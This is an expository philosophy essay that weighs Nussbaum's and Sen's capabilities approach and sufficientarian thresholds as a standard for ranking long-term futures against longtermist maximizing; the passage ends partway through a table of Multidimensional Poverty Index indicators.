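# Capability thresholds as a standard for judging long-term futures

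## What is the capabilities approach, and what would it replace?

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going, and how well a society treats them, by what each person is able to do and be. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?". The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who had reached a similar idea through Aristotle, later joined her work to his. Much of the approach's influence has been in development policy. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, recalls that Mahbub ul Haq asked him in 1989 to help build an index for comparing countries. This became the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines length of life, education and income.

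Nussbaum's version adds a list of ten capabilities and entitles every person to a minimum level of each. She and Sen wrote mainly about existing societies. A capability standard for the very long-term future would have to replace the one that philosophers writing on that subject have often used, which is to add up the value of all the lives a future would contain and prefer the future with the largest total.

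### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something that a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Sen explains the difference with Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. While fasting, Gandhi was no better nourished than a famine victim. But he could have eaten and the famine victim could not, a difference we would miss if we looked only at functionings.

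An opportunity is real only if the person can actually use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote, even though nobody is stopping her. It also matters which opportunities a person can have together. A poor single parent may be able either to take a job with long hours or to stay at home and look after her children properly, but not both, so counting her options separately would overstate her freedom.

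### The case against income and satisfaction

National income per head was long the usual measure of how well a country was doing. Nussbaum (1997), in *Capabilities and Human Rights*, uses a schoolroom scene from Dickens's *Hard Times* to show that this measure leaves out how the money is distributed. A teacher tells the class that a nation has fifty millions of money and asks whether it is prosperous. Sissy, a pupil, cannot say because she does not know who has got the money or whether any of it is hers. South Africa used to do well on income per head despite enormous inequalities.

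Sen's objection would hold even if everyone had the same income, because people differ in what they can turn money into, and equal resources can leave them with very unequal lives. A person in a wheelchair needs more money than others to get around equally well, and a pregnant woman needs more food to be equally well nourished. Where custom keeps girls out of school, it costs more to teach a girl to read than to teach a boy.

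Economists in the utilitarian tradition look at satisfaction instead, meaning how far people get what they want or how content they feel. But people adjust to their circumstances. Preferences formed by adjusting to what is available are called adaptive preferences, and the standard case is contentment with deprivation. Nussbaum takes her evidence from Sen, who used a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 48.5 percent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the less clear-cut category, the figures were 45.6 percent of widowers and no widows.

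Nussbaum thinks that women who had gone hungry for years, and whose society told them they were made for suffering, probably did not recognize fatigue as a symptom of anything. The survey alone cannot establish this, because it records only what people said. Reading the answers as distorted requires independent evidence that the widows were unwell, and for that Nussbaum relies on the notoriously poor health of widows in India generally. The principle does not depend on the survey, however. If people can be hungry and content at the same time, contentment is a poor guide to whether they have enough to eat. Adjustment also works in the other direction, since the rich get used to luxuries and suffer without them.

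Adaptive preferences are a problem for measuring lives by satisfaction, but a utilitarian who found a better measure of welfare could still add it up across people. Sen separately objects to the adding itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a society seeking the largest total of welfare would give each extra dollar to whoever could get the most welfare out of it. Sick and disabled people often need more money to reach the same level, so resources would flow away from them and towards people who are easier to benefit. The philosopher John Rawls had made the related objection that a total can be good enough while some individuals live in acute deprivation. For judging long-term futures, the objection to adding matters more than the one about satisfaction, because a better measure of welfare would not answer it.

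### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives the list of central capabilities at some length. In brief, they are:

1. **Life**: living out a human life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health**: good health, enough food, adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity**: freedom of movement, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought**: the educated use of one's mind, with freedom of expression and religion.
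5. **Emotions**: love, grief, gratitude and justified anger, in a life that fear has not stunted.
6. **Practical reason**: forming one's own idea of the good and planning one's life by it.
7. **Affiliation**: living with others and caring about them, and being treated as their equal in worth.
8. **Other species**: living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
9. **Play**: laughter and recreation.
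10. **Control over one's environment**: a say in politics, and property and work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum bases the list on human dignity, arguing that a life worthy of it requires each of the ten capabilities. A society, however rich, is not fully just unless it secures every capability for all its citizens up to an appropriate threshold, the level at which a person has enough of it. More of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another, and each person counts as an end, never merely as a means to the ends of others.

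The step from dignity to these ten items is a matter of judgement, and Nussbaum treats it as one. She revised the list in the 1990s after visits to development projects in India, and she expects further changes. She hopes that people with very different religions and philosophies can agree on the list as a basis for politics, each for their own reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had earlier justified it by analysing essential human traits rather than by starting from dignity.

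On this view, a government should secure the capabilities and let adults decide what to do with them. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast. The American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in political life, can support everyone's right to vote but would object to a law that made them vote. Children are an exception. Compulsory schooling forces a functioning on them for the sake of the capabilities they will have as adults.

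Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are innate, such as an infant's undeveloped power to reason. Internal capabilities are developed states that make the person herself ready for the functioning. Most adults everywhere have the internal capability to speak and think according to their conscience. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities plus the outside conditions needed to use them. Citizens of a repressive regime can form political opinions but cannot safely voice them, so they have the internal capability without the combined one. Public policy should aim at combined capabilities, so it can fail either by neglecting people's development or by leaving them in surroundings where they cannot use their abilities.

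### Sen and the fixed list

Sen, like Nussbaum, names capabilities that matter, though summaries of the approach sometimes suggest that he refuses to. In the 1979 lecture he named the abilities to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in the social life of the community, and he has discussed many others since. But he declines to fix one list for all purposes. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he warns against building a mausoleum for such a list, and he repeats the image in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), where he sets out his reasons.

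Sen argues that leaving a capability off a final list gives it zero weight in every exercise, whatever the purpose. But the weight a capability deserves changes with circumstances. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. After the internet arrived, that became an important capability for all Indians. Public argument can also reveal capabilities that earlier theorists overlooked, such as freedom from fixed family roles, which feminist economists identified.

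Sen is also unwilling to fix the weights. If nourishment always came before shelter, even a tiny improvement in diet would count for more than a large improvement in housing. That may be roughly right where people are dying of hunger, but it is wrong where they are well fed and lack shelter. Sen leaves both the selection and the weighting to public reasoning, meaning open and informed discussion that includes views from outside the society.

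Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. Freedoms conflict. For example, when rich people are free to make large political donations, everyone else's votes are worth less. Some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. She argues that anyone with a conception of justice has to say which freedoms are fundamental, and that once Sen does so, he has committed himself to a list.

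Nussbaum and Sen are closer than their exchange suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and leaves its details to each country's citizens, legislatures and courts. Sen calls the list extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation. Their remaining disagreement matters a great deal for the long term. Sen denies that pure theory can settle a list "for all societies for all time to come", but a standard for judging the next million years seems to need something close to that. As Nussbaum points out, Sen also says little about where a minimum level of each capability would lie, so anyone who wants a threshold standard for the future has to begin with her version.

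### The standard under challenge

A maximizing standard ranks futures by their total of some value, so the best future is the one with the largest total. This standard easily leads to longtermism when combined with an estimate of how many people might live in the future. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions.

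The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney lay out the standard argument for the strong view in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023). Technologies such as nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology pose a worrying risk of existential catastrophe, which means premature human extinction or some other irreversible outcome about as bad. Society could reduce this risk significantly in several ways. The stakes are enormous because humanity could last for millions or billions of years. A typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion), nearly all of them more than a century away. Orthodox decision theory values an option by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With 10¹⁶ expected future lives, cutting the chance of imminent extinction by one in a billion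 would be worth ten million lives. Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the far-future benefits of reducing these risks vastly exceed any plausible benefit achievable within the next hundred years.

Greaves and Tarsney assume the premises to see how much follows, and they find that less follows than many longtermists suppose. The argument concerns the value of possible actions and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. It directly supports only the claim that certain people, such as philanthropists and some policymakers, have very strong reasons, based on the far future, to direct significantly more resources to a few technological risks. Even this modest conclusion depends on the idea that more good lives make a future more valuable. A standard based on whether each person has enough puts that idea in doubt.

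### A measure is not yet a rule

Measuring how well people are doing by their capabilities does not by itself rule out maximizing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the "metric" of a theory of justice, which specifies which capabilities are valuable, from its "rule", which specifies how to distribute them. People who agree on the metric may still favor different rules, such as the largest total, equal shares, or enough for everyone. Nussbaum writes that the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick could accept capabilities as the right way to compare how well people are doing and still deny that the comparison has anything to do with justice. Sen has never committed himself to a single rule.

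Sen uses medical care to show how much the rule matters. Given the same care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who wanted only to equalize the capability for a long life would have an argument for giving women less medical attention than men with the same health problems. Sen thinks this would clearly be unfair, and concludes that a theory of justice cannot consider only capabilities.

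Capabilities can also be maximized. A planner could weight the combinations of functionings open to each person by how much people value them, add up the results over everyone, and choose the policy with the largest sum. This has advantages over maximizing happiness, because people decide for themselves what to do with their options and the planner does not have to assume that everyone is after contentment. But it can still require choosing a future in which a tenth of people never learn to read over one, with the same population, in which everyone can. If the other nine-tenths have far wider options in the first future, their gains can be large enough to give it the larger total.

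Disagreement about the weights does not always prevent the sum either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four people who value literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as health. If *w* is the weight of literacy relative to health, one unit of literacy with two of health is worth *w* + 2, and two units of literacy with one of health are worth 2*w* + 1. The first bundle is better whenever *w* is less than 1, so all four people must prefer it. Sen uses this kind of partial agreement to show that public reasoning can guide action without a complete ranking. A maximizer can use it too, and accept that some options will stay unranked.

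The longtermist argument also applies if we measure capabilities instead of happiness in each of the 10¹⁶ lives, because almost all of the total would still lie in the far future. If Nussbaum's theory leads to a different conclusion, it must be because of its thresholds.

Sufficientarianism is the family of views on which it matters especially, or only, that everyone has enough. Sufficientarians disagree about how to rank outcomes in which some people fall short, and about whether gains above the threshold matter at all. Nussbaum's theory belongs to this family, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is deliberately partial. She specifies the minimum that governments must guarantee and does not address what justice requires once everyone has it. That limit is sensible for a government whose citizens cannot all read, but it leaves the theory with no way to choose between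 two futures in which everyone is above every threshold.

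## Why can more of one capability not make up for too little of another?

Nussbaum's minimum consists of ten central capabilities. They are non-tradeable, meaning that a society has to secure each one separately. If a country has superb hospitals but jails people for criticizing the government, building another hospital does nothing to make up for the jailings.

### Different in kind, and owed separately

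Nussbaum (2011) says in *Creating Capabilities* that the central capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, so putting them all on one numerical scale distorts them. Anyone who wants to produce one of them has to understand its specific nature.

This is a claim about incommensurability, meaning the lack of a common scale, and it does not by itself show that capabilities can't be traded off. If we had no way to compare health with free speech, we could not say that a shortage of free speech matters more than a surplus of health. Yet Nussbaum says this whenever the shortage is below the threshold and the surplus above it. The legal scholar Mark Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of her theory, concludes that it depends on being able to compare capabilities across the threshold. Separate minimums are also possible on a common scale. An examiner could mark a driver's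 theory test and road test out of the same hundred points and still require the driver to pass both.

Nussbaum's better argument is that each capability is something people are owed. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2014), she writes that people who have to do without one of their entitlements suffer a particular kind of harm, because they are victims of injustice. Giving them more of something else may improve their lives, but they still lack what they were owed. She therefore treats the central capabilities as limits on the pursuit of overall well-being. A government should not, for example, take away anyone's freedom of religion to make its citizens better off on the whole. Nussbaum compares this to a doctrine of the Indian Supreme Court, under which some features of the constitution are so essential that even an amendment cannot remove them.

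Nussbaum allows for emergencies, and for temporary priorities when a government cannot do everything at once. But a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has still failed its citizens. If someone would give up the capability for play in return for better health care, Nussbaum would say that they disagree with her about whether play belongs on the list. Every item on the list therefore has to be important enough that no amount of the other nine could replace it.

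### Three capabilities and a threshold of five

To illustrate the rule, suppose that we can score three capabilities from 0 to 10 and that the threshold for each is 5. Suppose also that everyone in a given future has the same scores, so that nobody gains at anyone else's expense.

| Future | Health | Education | Political say | Sum | Meets every threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | No |
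| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 9 | 4.9 | 22.9 | No |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | No |
| E | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 | No |

Future A has a higher total score than B, 20 to 15, but only B meets every threshold. People in A are healthy and well educated but have almost no say in how they are governed. Raising their health score from 9 to 10 would increase A's total, but A would still fail.

The sum also assumes that a point of health is worth a point of political say, which the threshold test does not need to assume. If political say has weight *w* and health and education each have weight 1, A is worth 18 + 2*w* and B is worth 10 + 5*w*, so B scores higher whenever *w* is greater than 8/3. A maximizer who thought political say three times as important as health or education would agree with Nussbaum about these two futures.

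They would be much less likely to agree about B and C. C is worth 18 + 4.9*w*, so B beats it only if *w* is greater than 80. If C's political score were 4.99, *w* would have to be greater than 800. No finite weight gives the same answer as the threshold rule in every case, because the shortfall from the threshold can always be made smaller. So calling a capability non-tradeable cannot just mean that it is very important.

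Under the rule as stated, B passes and C fails, but that doesn't establish that B is better. The people in C are far healthier and better educated, and they miss the political threshold by a tenth of a point. To rank B higher, we also need absolute priority, the rule that any gain below the threshold outweighs every gain above it. Stein and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer both read Nussbaum as accepting absolute priority. Alexander Kaufman has suggested that the priority she gives to gains below the threshold may be weaker, but Stein thinks this is a misreading.

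Nussbaum comes very close to giving fundamental entitlements absolute priority in a passage that Stein quotes. If some options violate such an entitlement and others do not, she sees an extremely strong case for ruling out the ones that do. The only reason she can think of for keeping one is a suspicion that the list of entitlements is badly drawn up or the levels are too high.

That gives her a possible answer about C. If B's victory seems absurd, perhaps 5 was the wrong threshold for political say. But a planner who lowers the threshold to 4.9 after seeing how much health and education would be lost by keeping it at 5 is still trading political say for health and education, just while setting the threshold. Stein describes the theory as working this way, with Nussbaum considering cost when she sets the thresholds and ignoring it afterwards.

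The verdict on C is easier to accept where a capability has a natural step. A person who can almost read a ballot paper cannot use it without help, so the last bit of literacy makes a large difference. Length of life has no such step. Somebody who dies a month short of a normal lifespan has lost a month, and it is hard to believe that a whole population should give up most of its education to prevent that. Any sharp threshold will produce some cases like this one, wherever it is set.

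### The tragic question

Futures D and E both fail, each by one point in a different capability. The rule does not rank them, which is different from calling them equally good. If they were equally good, raising health in D from 4 to 4.1 would make D better, but someone who is unsure how to compare poor health with poor education is unlikely to think that a tenth of a point is enough to decide between them.

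Suppose a government can fund clinics or schools but not both, with D and E as the respective results. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Here no option is, because either choice leaves people without something they are entitled to.

Cost-benefit analysis addresses only the obvious question. An analyst estimates the good and bad effects of clinics and of schools, usually in money, and recommends whichever has the larger net benefit. If the analyst recommends clinics, the children's lost schooling is counted as a cost that the larger benefit outweighs. The result does not distinguish this loss from the loss of a new car park. Nussbaum argues that the method often hides the tragedy by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

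She does not want governments to stop using cost-benefit analysis. In a passage Stein quotes, she calls it a handy model for complex choices among plural and diverse goods. Stein finds this hard to believe because he thinks cost-benefit analysis simply means reducing competing options to a single scale of value.

Asking the tragic question does not help the government choose between clinics and schools, but according to Nussbaum it leads people to think about how to design a society in which such choices come up less often. A utilitarian could reply that a good planner does this anyway. If a different tax system would pay for both clinics and schools, and the benefits exceed the costs, the planner will recommend it. If the benefits do not exceed the costs, the utilitarian has nothing left to do, while Nussbaum would say that the children still have an unmet claim.

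### Freedom from duress

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue for separate thresholds without relying on Nussbaum's account of dignity. They hold that people have enough when they are free from duress, meaning significant pressure against succeeding in a central area of human life. The pressure must be strong enough to impede any normal human being in the same situation. Like Nussbaum, they are concerned with opportunity, so someone who ignores good opportunities is not under duress.

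Axelsen and Nielsen imagine two societies with the same total welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has enough health, education, political freedom and respect from others. In Squandaria, many people lack one or more of these, but the country has wonderful facilities for counting blades of grass, and the pleasure people get from counting exactly makes up for the welfare they lose elsewhere. They think Succeedia is clearly the better and more just society, and that anyone who looks only at welfare has to rate the two equally.

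The grass-counting example is a good argument against measuring lives by welfare alone. It supports non-tradeability less well, because counting grass is a silly thing to get instead of health, and a defender of trade-offs would choose something more valuable. Axelsen and Nielsen give a more relevant case, in which one person has fantastic opportunities for close relationships but very poor ones for education, and another has average opportunities for both. They deny that we can simply call the two equally well off. They argue that each central capability gives access to a part of a successful life that the others cannot provide, and that a person with only one good path open to them is not free to choose how to succeed. This seems right when education is very poor. It is less obvious when education is slightly below the threshold, so the difficulty with future C remains.

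Separate thresholds also help answer an objection from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In his example, two people who both have plenty apply for a job, and the employer rejects one because of his race. He will still have a fulfilling life, so if all that matters is having enough, he seems to have no complaint. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that he does not have enough, because discrimination puts pressure on his social standing and self-respect, and his money does not relieve it.

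In some areas, what counts as enough depends on what other people have. If a country gives its aristocrats a second vote, everyone else still has one vote but has less influence and lower status. Housing is different, since a decent flat stays decent when someone else buys a mansion. But large differences in wealth can give the rich more political influence and leave others with too little.

### The umbel view

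Nielsen (2025) has since developed these ideas into a book-length theory called the umbel view. An umbel is a flower head whose stalks spread from one point, as in cow parsley. The theory similarly has basic needs at the bottom and several separate areas of life above. On this view, justice is fulfilled if and only if nobody is below the threshold in any of them.

Nielsen's chapter *Spheres, Capabilities, and Thresholds* (2025) proposes eight spheres of capabilities: basic needs, health, education, meaningful work, political equality, community, social status and reasonable autonomy. Nielsen intends the list as a starting point for public and academic debate. It overlaps a good deal with Nussbaum's list but has no separate spheres for play or other species.

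Unlike Nussbaum, Nielsen has a partial rule for cases in which not every threshold can be met. *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism* (2025), the chapter that sets out the framework, gives basic needs absolute priority but leaves the priority among the other spheres indeterminate. Inequalities matter if and only if someone is below a threshold. The priority rule does not rank futures D and E, because health and education are both outside the sphere of basic needs. If the first column measured basic needs instead of health, E would be better, because people in E would have enough food and shelter and people in D would not.

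This makes the theory more useful in an emergency, but it brings back the problem of tiny differences. The umbel view ranks a future that scores 5 on basic needs and 1 on education above one that scores 4.9 on basic needs and 6 on education, even though hardly anyone in the first can read. Sen's objection to always putting nourishment before shelter also applies here.

### Capabilities that support or damage others

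So far the three scores have been independent, which is unrealistic. In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people who are badly off in one respect are often badly off in several, because each disadvantage reinforces the others. They also call some functionings "fertile", meaning that having them helps to secure others.

Axelsen and Nielsen defend keeping capabilities apart against the objection that, if friendship improves people's health, more friendship could make up for less health care. They reply that friendship then matters both in itself and as a means to health. Its value as a means depends entirely on how much healthier people actually become, and any other equally cheap way of making them healthier would do just as well.

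Suppose that excellent education in future A leads people to demand a say in government, and this raises their political score from 2 to 5. The future now scores 9, 9, 5, and it passes because people have a political say, which they got through their education. If the same education had no effect on politics, the political score would still be 2 and the future would still fail. Fertile functionings are therefore a reason to spend money in one place rather than another, but they don't change the test.

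These links also vary in strength. Material poverty lowers people's social status more in some societies than in others, and laws and customs can change the size of this effect. Axelsen and Nielsen take this as a reason to track each capability separately, since a combined score would hide this variation. Nielsen's later book concludes that policy should give particular priority to groups who fall short in several spheres at once.

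Nussbaum likewise says that, of two ways to promote a capability, we should prefer the one that also promotes others. She cites an experiment described by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner in which well-meaning people tried to improve a model of a developing society. Typically they attacked one serious problem, such as malaria, without considering what insecticides would do to farming or what a sudden fall in deaths would do to the population. After a few simulated generations, the society was worse off than at the start. This is a good argument for watching all the capabilities at once, especially over long periods, but it does not favor thresholds over totals, because a maximizer who tracked the same effects would also have avoided the mistake.

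### Can one shortfall use up everything?

The most serious practical objection to non-tradeable minimums is that trying to meet one of them may absorb unlimited resources. Some people will die young whatever anyone does for them, but another doctor, hospital or research project can often help them slightly, or slightly raise their chance of a large improvement. Stein calls claims to this kind of help insatiable entitlements. If shortfalls have absolute priority, a society has to keep paying for small improvements as long as it has anything left above the thresholds.

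Suppose political say in Future A is so hard to improve that giving up a whole point of health or education raises it by only a tenth of a point. People in A are four points above the threshold in both health and education. Giving up all eight points would raise political say from 2 to 2.8 and leave them with 5, 5, 2.8. The sum would fall from 20 to 12.8, and A would still fail because political say would remain below its threshold.

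Nussbaum could try to limit the claim. In a footnote to *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she distinguishes the ability to be healthy, which involves luck that no just society could or should eliminate, from access to the social bases of health. If people are entitled only to the social bases, a person with an incurable disease may have received everything they are owed. Stein objects that the social bases include money, and a society could always spend more of it. Capping the amount would solve the problem, but the theory would then guarantee people resources instead of capabilities, and Sen's objection to judging lives by resources would apply to it.

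Nussbaum rejects another possible solution, which is to set lower thresholds for people with severe disabilities. She discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, Sesha, who has a severe intellectual disability and cannot reach every threshold. Nussbaum wants society to give Sesha as many of the capabilities as possible directly and to provide the rest through a guardian. She fears that a separate standard for people like Sesha would make it too easy to give up on goals that are merely difficult and expensive. Stein answers that a single threshold low enough to avoid insatiable entitlements would be ridiculously low for everyone else.

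In practice, competition for resources among people below the thresholds softens this demand. Most societies have many such people, and Nussbaum has no rule that sends the money to those who are hardest to help. Stein notes that she supports costly one-to-one help for disabled children in rich countries and universal primary schooling in poor ones, which is roughly what a utilitarian would recommend. He thinks she relies on utilitarian reasoning here without admitting it. As a society got richer, competition would soften the demand less. In a very prosperous future, the shortfalls that are cheap to fix would be gone, and the expensive ones would compete only with things people want above the thresholds, so absolute priority would be at its most demanding.

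### Changing the options

Nussbaum's main reply to conflicts between capabilities is that we should not take them as fixed. In a passage that Stein quotes, she writes that if the list and the thresholds are well designed, a conflict is a sign that society "has gone wrong somewhere". The remedy is to change institutions until people can have both capabilities.

Nussbaum's best example is Indian schooling. A poor family may need a child's wages, so that sending the child to school means less to eat. An economist could ask how much lost income a year of schooling is worth. The states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu made the choice less necessary by reducing corruption, offering school sessions at different hours, and serving a nutritious midday meal, which gave parents a reason to choose school over work for their children. Nussbaum reports that these states came close to full enrolment in elementary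 schools. In 2001 the Supreme Court ordered schools across India to serve the meal, with guidelines for calories and protein. More families could then have enough of both food and schooling, instead of too little of one.

This is a strong answer to conflicts that come from how a society is organized. It also suits long-term planning, since institutions that nobody can change this year may be easy to change over a century. But it is a weaker answer to Stein, whose hardest cases come from the limits of medicine. Changing institutions will not give a normal lifespan to a child with an incurable disease.

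Given enough time, medical research may make many of today's incurable diseases treatable. But spending on research is also the hardest to limit. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Stein quotes, pointed out that a society can always put more money into developing treatments that do not yet exist. Nussbaum's reply gives a reason to fund that research but no way to tell when a society has spent enough.

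## Where do the thresholds lie, and how is it known whether they are met?

In a real society, somebody has to decide how many years of schooling are enough, or how much say in politics, and then find out who has that much. This is harder than stipulating a threshold of 5 on a scale of 10.

### Dignity, need and contentment

Nussbaum ties every threshold to human dignity but does not specify the levels. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants each country to write the central capabilities into its constitution. Its legislature and courts then work out what each capability requires. The Indian Supreme Court's guidelines for school meals are an example. Nussbaum expects countries to set some thresholds differently. For example, Germany bans some antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and she thinks Germany's history can justify the difference.

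Thresholds set in this way have an authority that a philosopher's figures would lack, because the people who live under them can help choose them. But a judge still has to decide what dignity requires. Claassen and Düwell (2013), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory*, argue that Nussbaum's notion of a dignified human life cannot support the normative claims she bases on it. Two judges who disagree about whether nine years of schooling are enough probably have different ideas of a dignified life, and appealing to dignity will not settle which idea is right. Claassen and Düwell draw on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who started from what people need to act for any purpose.

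In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough compares Nussbaum's approach with the theory of basic needs that he and Len Doyal published in 1991. Doyal and Gough start from serious harm, which they understand as being unable to take part in the life of one's society. To avoid it, people need physical health and enough autonomy to make their own choices. This gives a way to set thresholds for other things, such as food. More food improves a starving person's health, but only up to a point. Enough food is the smallest amount that gives the best result for health, and nutritionists can look for that amount without relying on a constitution to set it.

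The philosopher Robert Huseby (2010) sets his main threshold for having enough at a reasonable chance of being content with one's life as a whole. Harry Frankfurt, who began the modern debate about sufficiency, held a similar view about money. Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that Frankfurt's standard is non-comparative, so whether one person has enough does not depend on how much others have.

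If having enough means having a reasonable chance of contentment, a billionaire who is miserable because he owns only one yacht has enough, since he has every chance of being content. The standard works less well for a widow who has learned to expect nothing and is content. Huseby also sets a lower threshold for basic needs such as food and shelter. Her hunger would put her below it, but her exclusion from school or politics would not.

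Elizabeth Anderson's standard is easier to apply than dignity and harder to meet by lowering people's hopes. Ziegler's *Can Justice Respect Needs and Nature?* quotes her view that citizens are entitled to enough capabilities to function as equals in a democracy. An official could check, for example, whether people have enough education to make informed claims in public, articulately enough to get a respectful hearing. But equal citizenship gives little guidance on some of Nussbaum's other capabilities, such as play. Anderson also accepts that additional principles are needed for people who lack the potential to function as equals.

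### Bounds and demands

Where a threshold should lie also depends on what it is for. *How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) distinguishes the bounds of justice from its demands. The bounds determine which claims are matters of justice. For example, nobody can demand that the state supply them with a fiancé, however lonely they are. The demands settle conflicts between claims within the bounds, such as when one group wants higher unemployment benefits and another wants better schools.

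Sufficientarians usually present their thresholds as demands, which exposes them to an objection from Paula Casal. In her example, every patient in a hospital already has enough medicine, food and comfort. The hospital then receives a donation of luxuries, such as delicious meals and great films, and the administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though every patient has enough.

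If claims of justice end once a person has enough, no patient ever had such a claim to the luxuries. Axelsen and Shields think this is a better way to understand thresholds, provided that someone can explain why having enough should end those claims. They consider three explanations.

A threshold could lie where more of a good stops being valuable. If a body can use only 100 units of vitamin K, a person with 99 units has a complaint against a person with 200, but a person with 100 does not. Most goods that matter to justice are not like this, since even very healthy and secure people can gain from more spending on their health and security. Doyal and Gough's method has the same limitation, because it is easier to find a stopping point for food than for medical research.

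Another explanation is that justice has a stopping point even if the goods do not. As Axelsen and Shields read Nussbaum, a flourishing person might still become healthier, but she does not need to in order to flourish, and justice is only concerned with flourishing. Huseby could say the same about contentment, and Axelsen and Nielsen about freedom from duress. Axelsen and Shields find this promising, partly because we can only be obliged to do what is possible, so full justice should be achievable. A critic can still ask why justice should be about flourishing and nothing else. Axelsen and Shields reply that every theory of justice faces a question like this about its basic value, which is true but does not answer the question.

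The last explanation Axelsen and Shields give is conceptual engineering, which means redefining a concept to serve a purpose better. If very rich people can describe their losses as injustices, the word "injustice" may become less useful for criticizing poverty. Axelsen and Shields say this argument needs support from another, since it assumes that some disadvantages matter more than others. The argument is also meant for the present world, where many people have too little, so its defenders can dismiss counterexamples set in imaginary worlds where almost everyone is rich. But some long-term futures may be like those worlds, and the argument gives us no reason to use the threshold in them.

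Treating thresholds as bounds also makes them easier for a maximizer to accept. A maximizer could agree that claims of justice end once everyone has enough and still think a future with a larger total is better for other reasons.

### The charge that any line is arbitrary

Most capabilities come in degrees, which makes an exact threshold hard to defend. If the threshold is nine years of schooling, a pupil one month short of it has an urgent claim to more schooling, and a pupil who reaches it has none. Nothing a pupil learns in that last month seems important enough to justify the difference.

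Axelsen and Shields reply that a threshold can have a grey area around it and still separate clear cases. They quote the philosopher Soran Reader, who compares the objection to arguing that, because twilight exists, there is no important difference between day and night. An adult who cannot read has clearly too little education, and a doctor clearly has enough.

Reader's comparison shows that the difference is real, but it doesn't tell us which side of the threshold people in the grey area are on. We need to know that if gains below the threshold have absolute priority. If the grey area runs from six years of schooling to twelve, we cannot say whether a pupil with nine years should have priority over everyone who has enough or be treated the same as them. If the threshold is blurred, it seems that priority should weaken gradually, so that no single point matters so much.

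Laws often draw sharp lines through gradual differences. People don't suddenly become wiser when they turn eighteen, but election officials need a voting age they can apply to everyone, and a country can choose any age within a sensible range. A court enforcing a right to education needs a figure for the same reason. This practical need justifies setting a threshold, but not the belief that crossing it makes a great moral difference.

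When comparing futures, we can also vary the threshold and check whether the ranking changes. If one future has fewer people with too little education whether we require six, nine or twelve years of schooling, it matters little that nine was an arbitrary choice. If the ranking changes, we cannot settle the comparison from the data alone and have to defend a particular threshold.

### How to count deprivations

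The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the best-known method for measuring poverty with several thresholds at once. It works as follows.

1. Choose the indicators and set a cutoff for each. A person below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator, and it makes no difference how far below they are.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. For each person, add up the weights of the indicators in which they are deprived. The sum is their deprivation score.
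4. Set a second cutoff, *k*, for the score. Anyone whose score is at least *k* counts as poor.
5. Find *H*, the share of the population that is poor, and *A*, the average score of the poor. The index is *M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

Suppose that 20 people out of 100 are poor and each is deprived in half of the weighted indicators. Then *H* is 0.2, *A* is 0.5, and *M*₀ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the same 20 people become deprived in three quarters of the weighted indicators, *M*₀ rises to 0.15, but *H* is still 0.2, so a government that published only the share of poor people would report no change.

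The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative use this method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The index has ten indicators, listed here with their cutoffs in shortened form.

| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | anyone under 70 with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child in the family has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
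| Years of schooling | no member old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a school-aged child is not attending, up to the age for finishing class eight | 1/6 |
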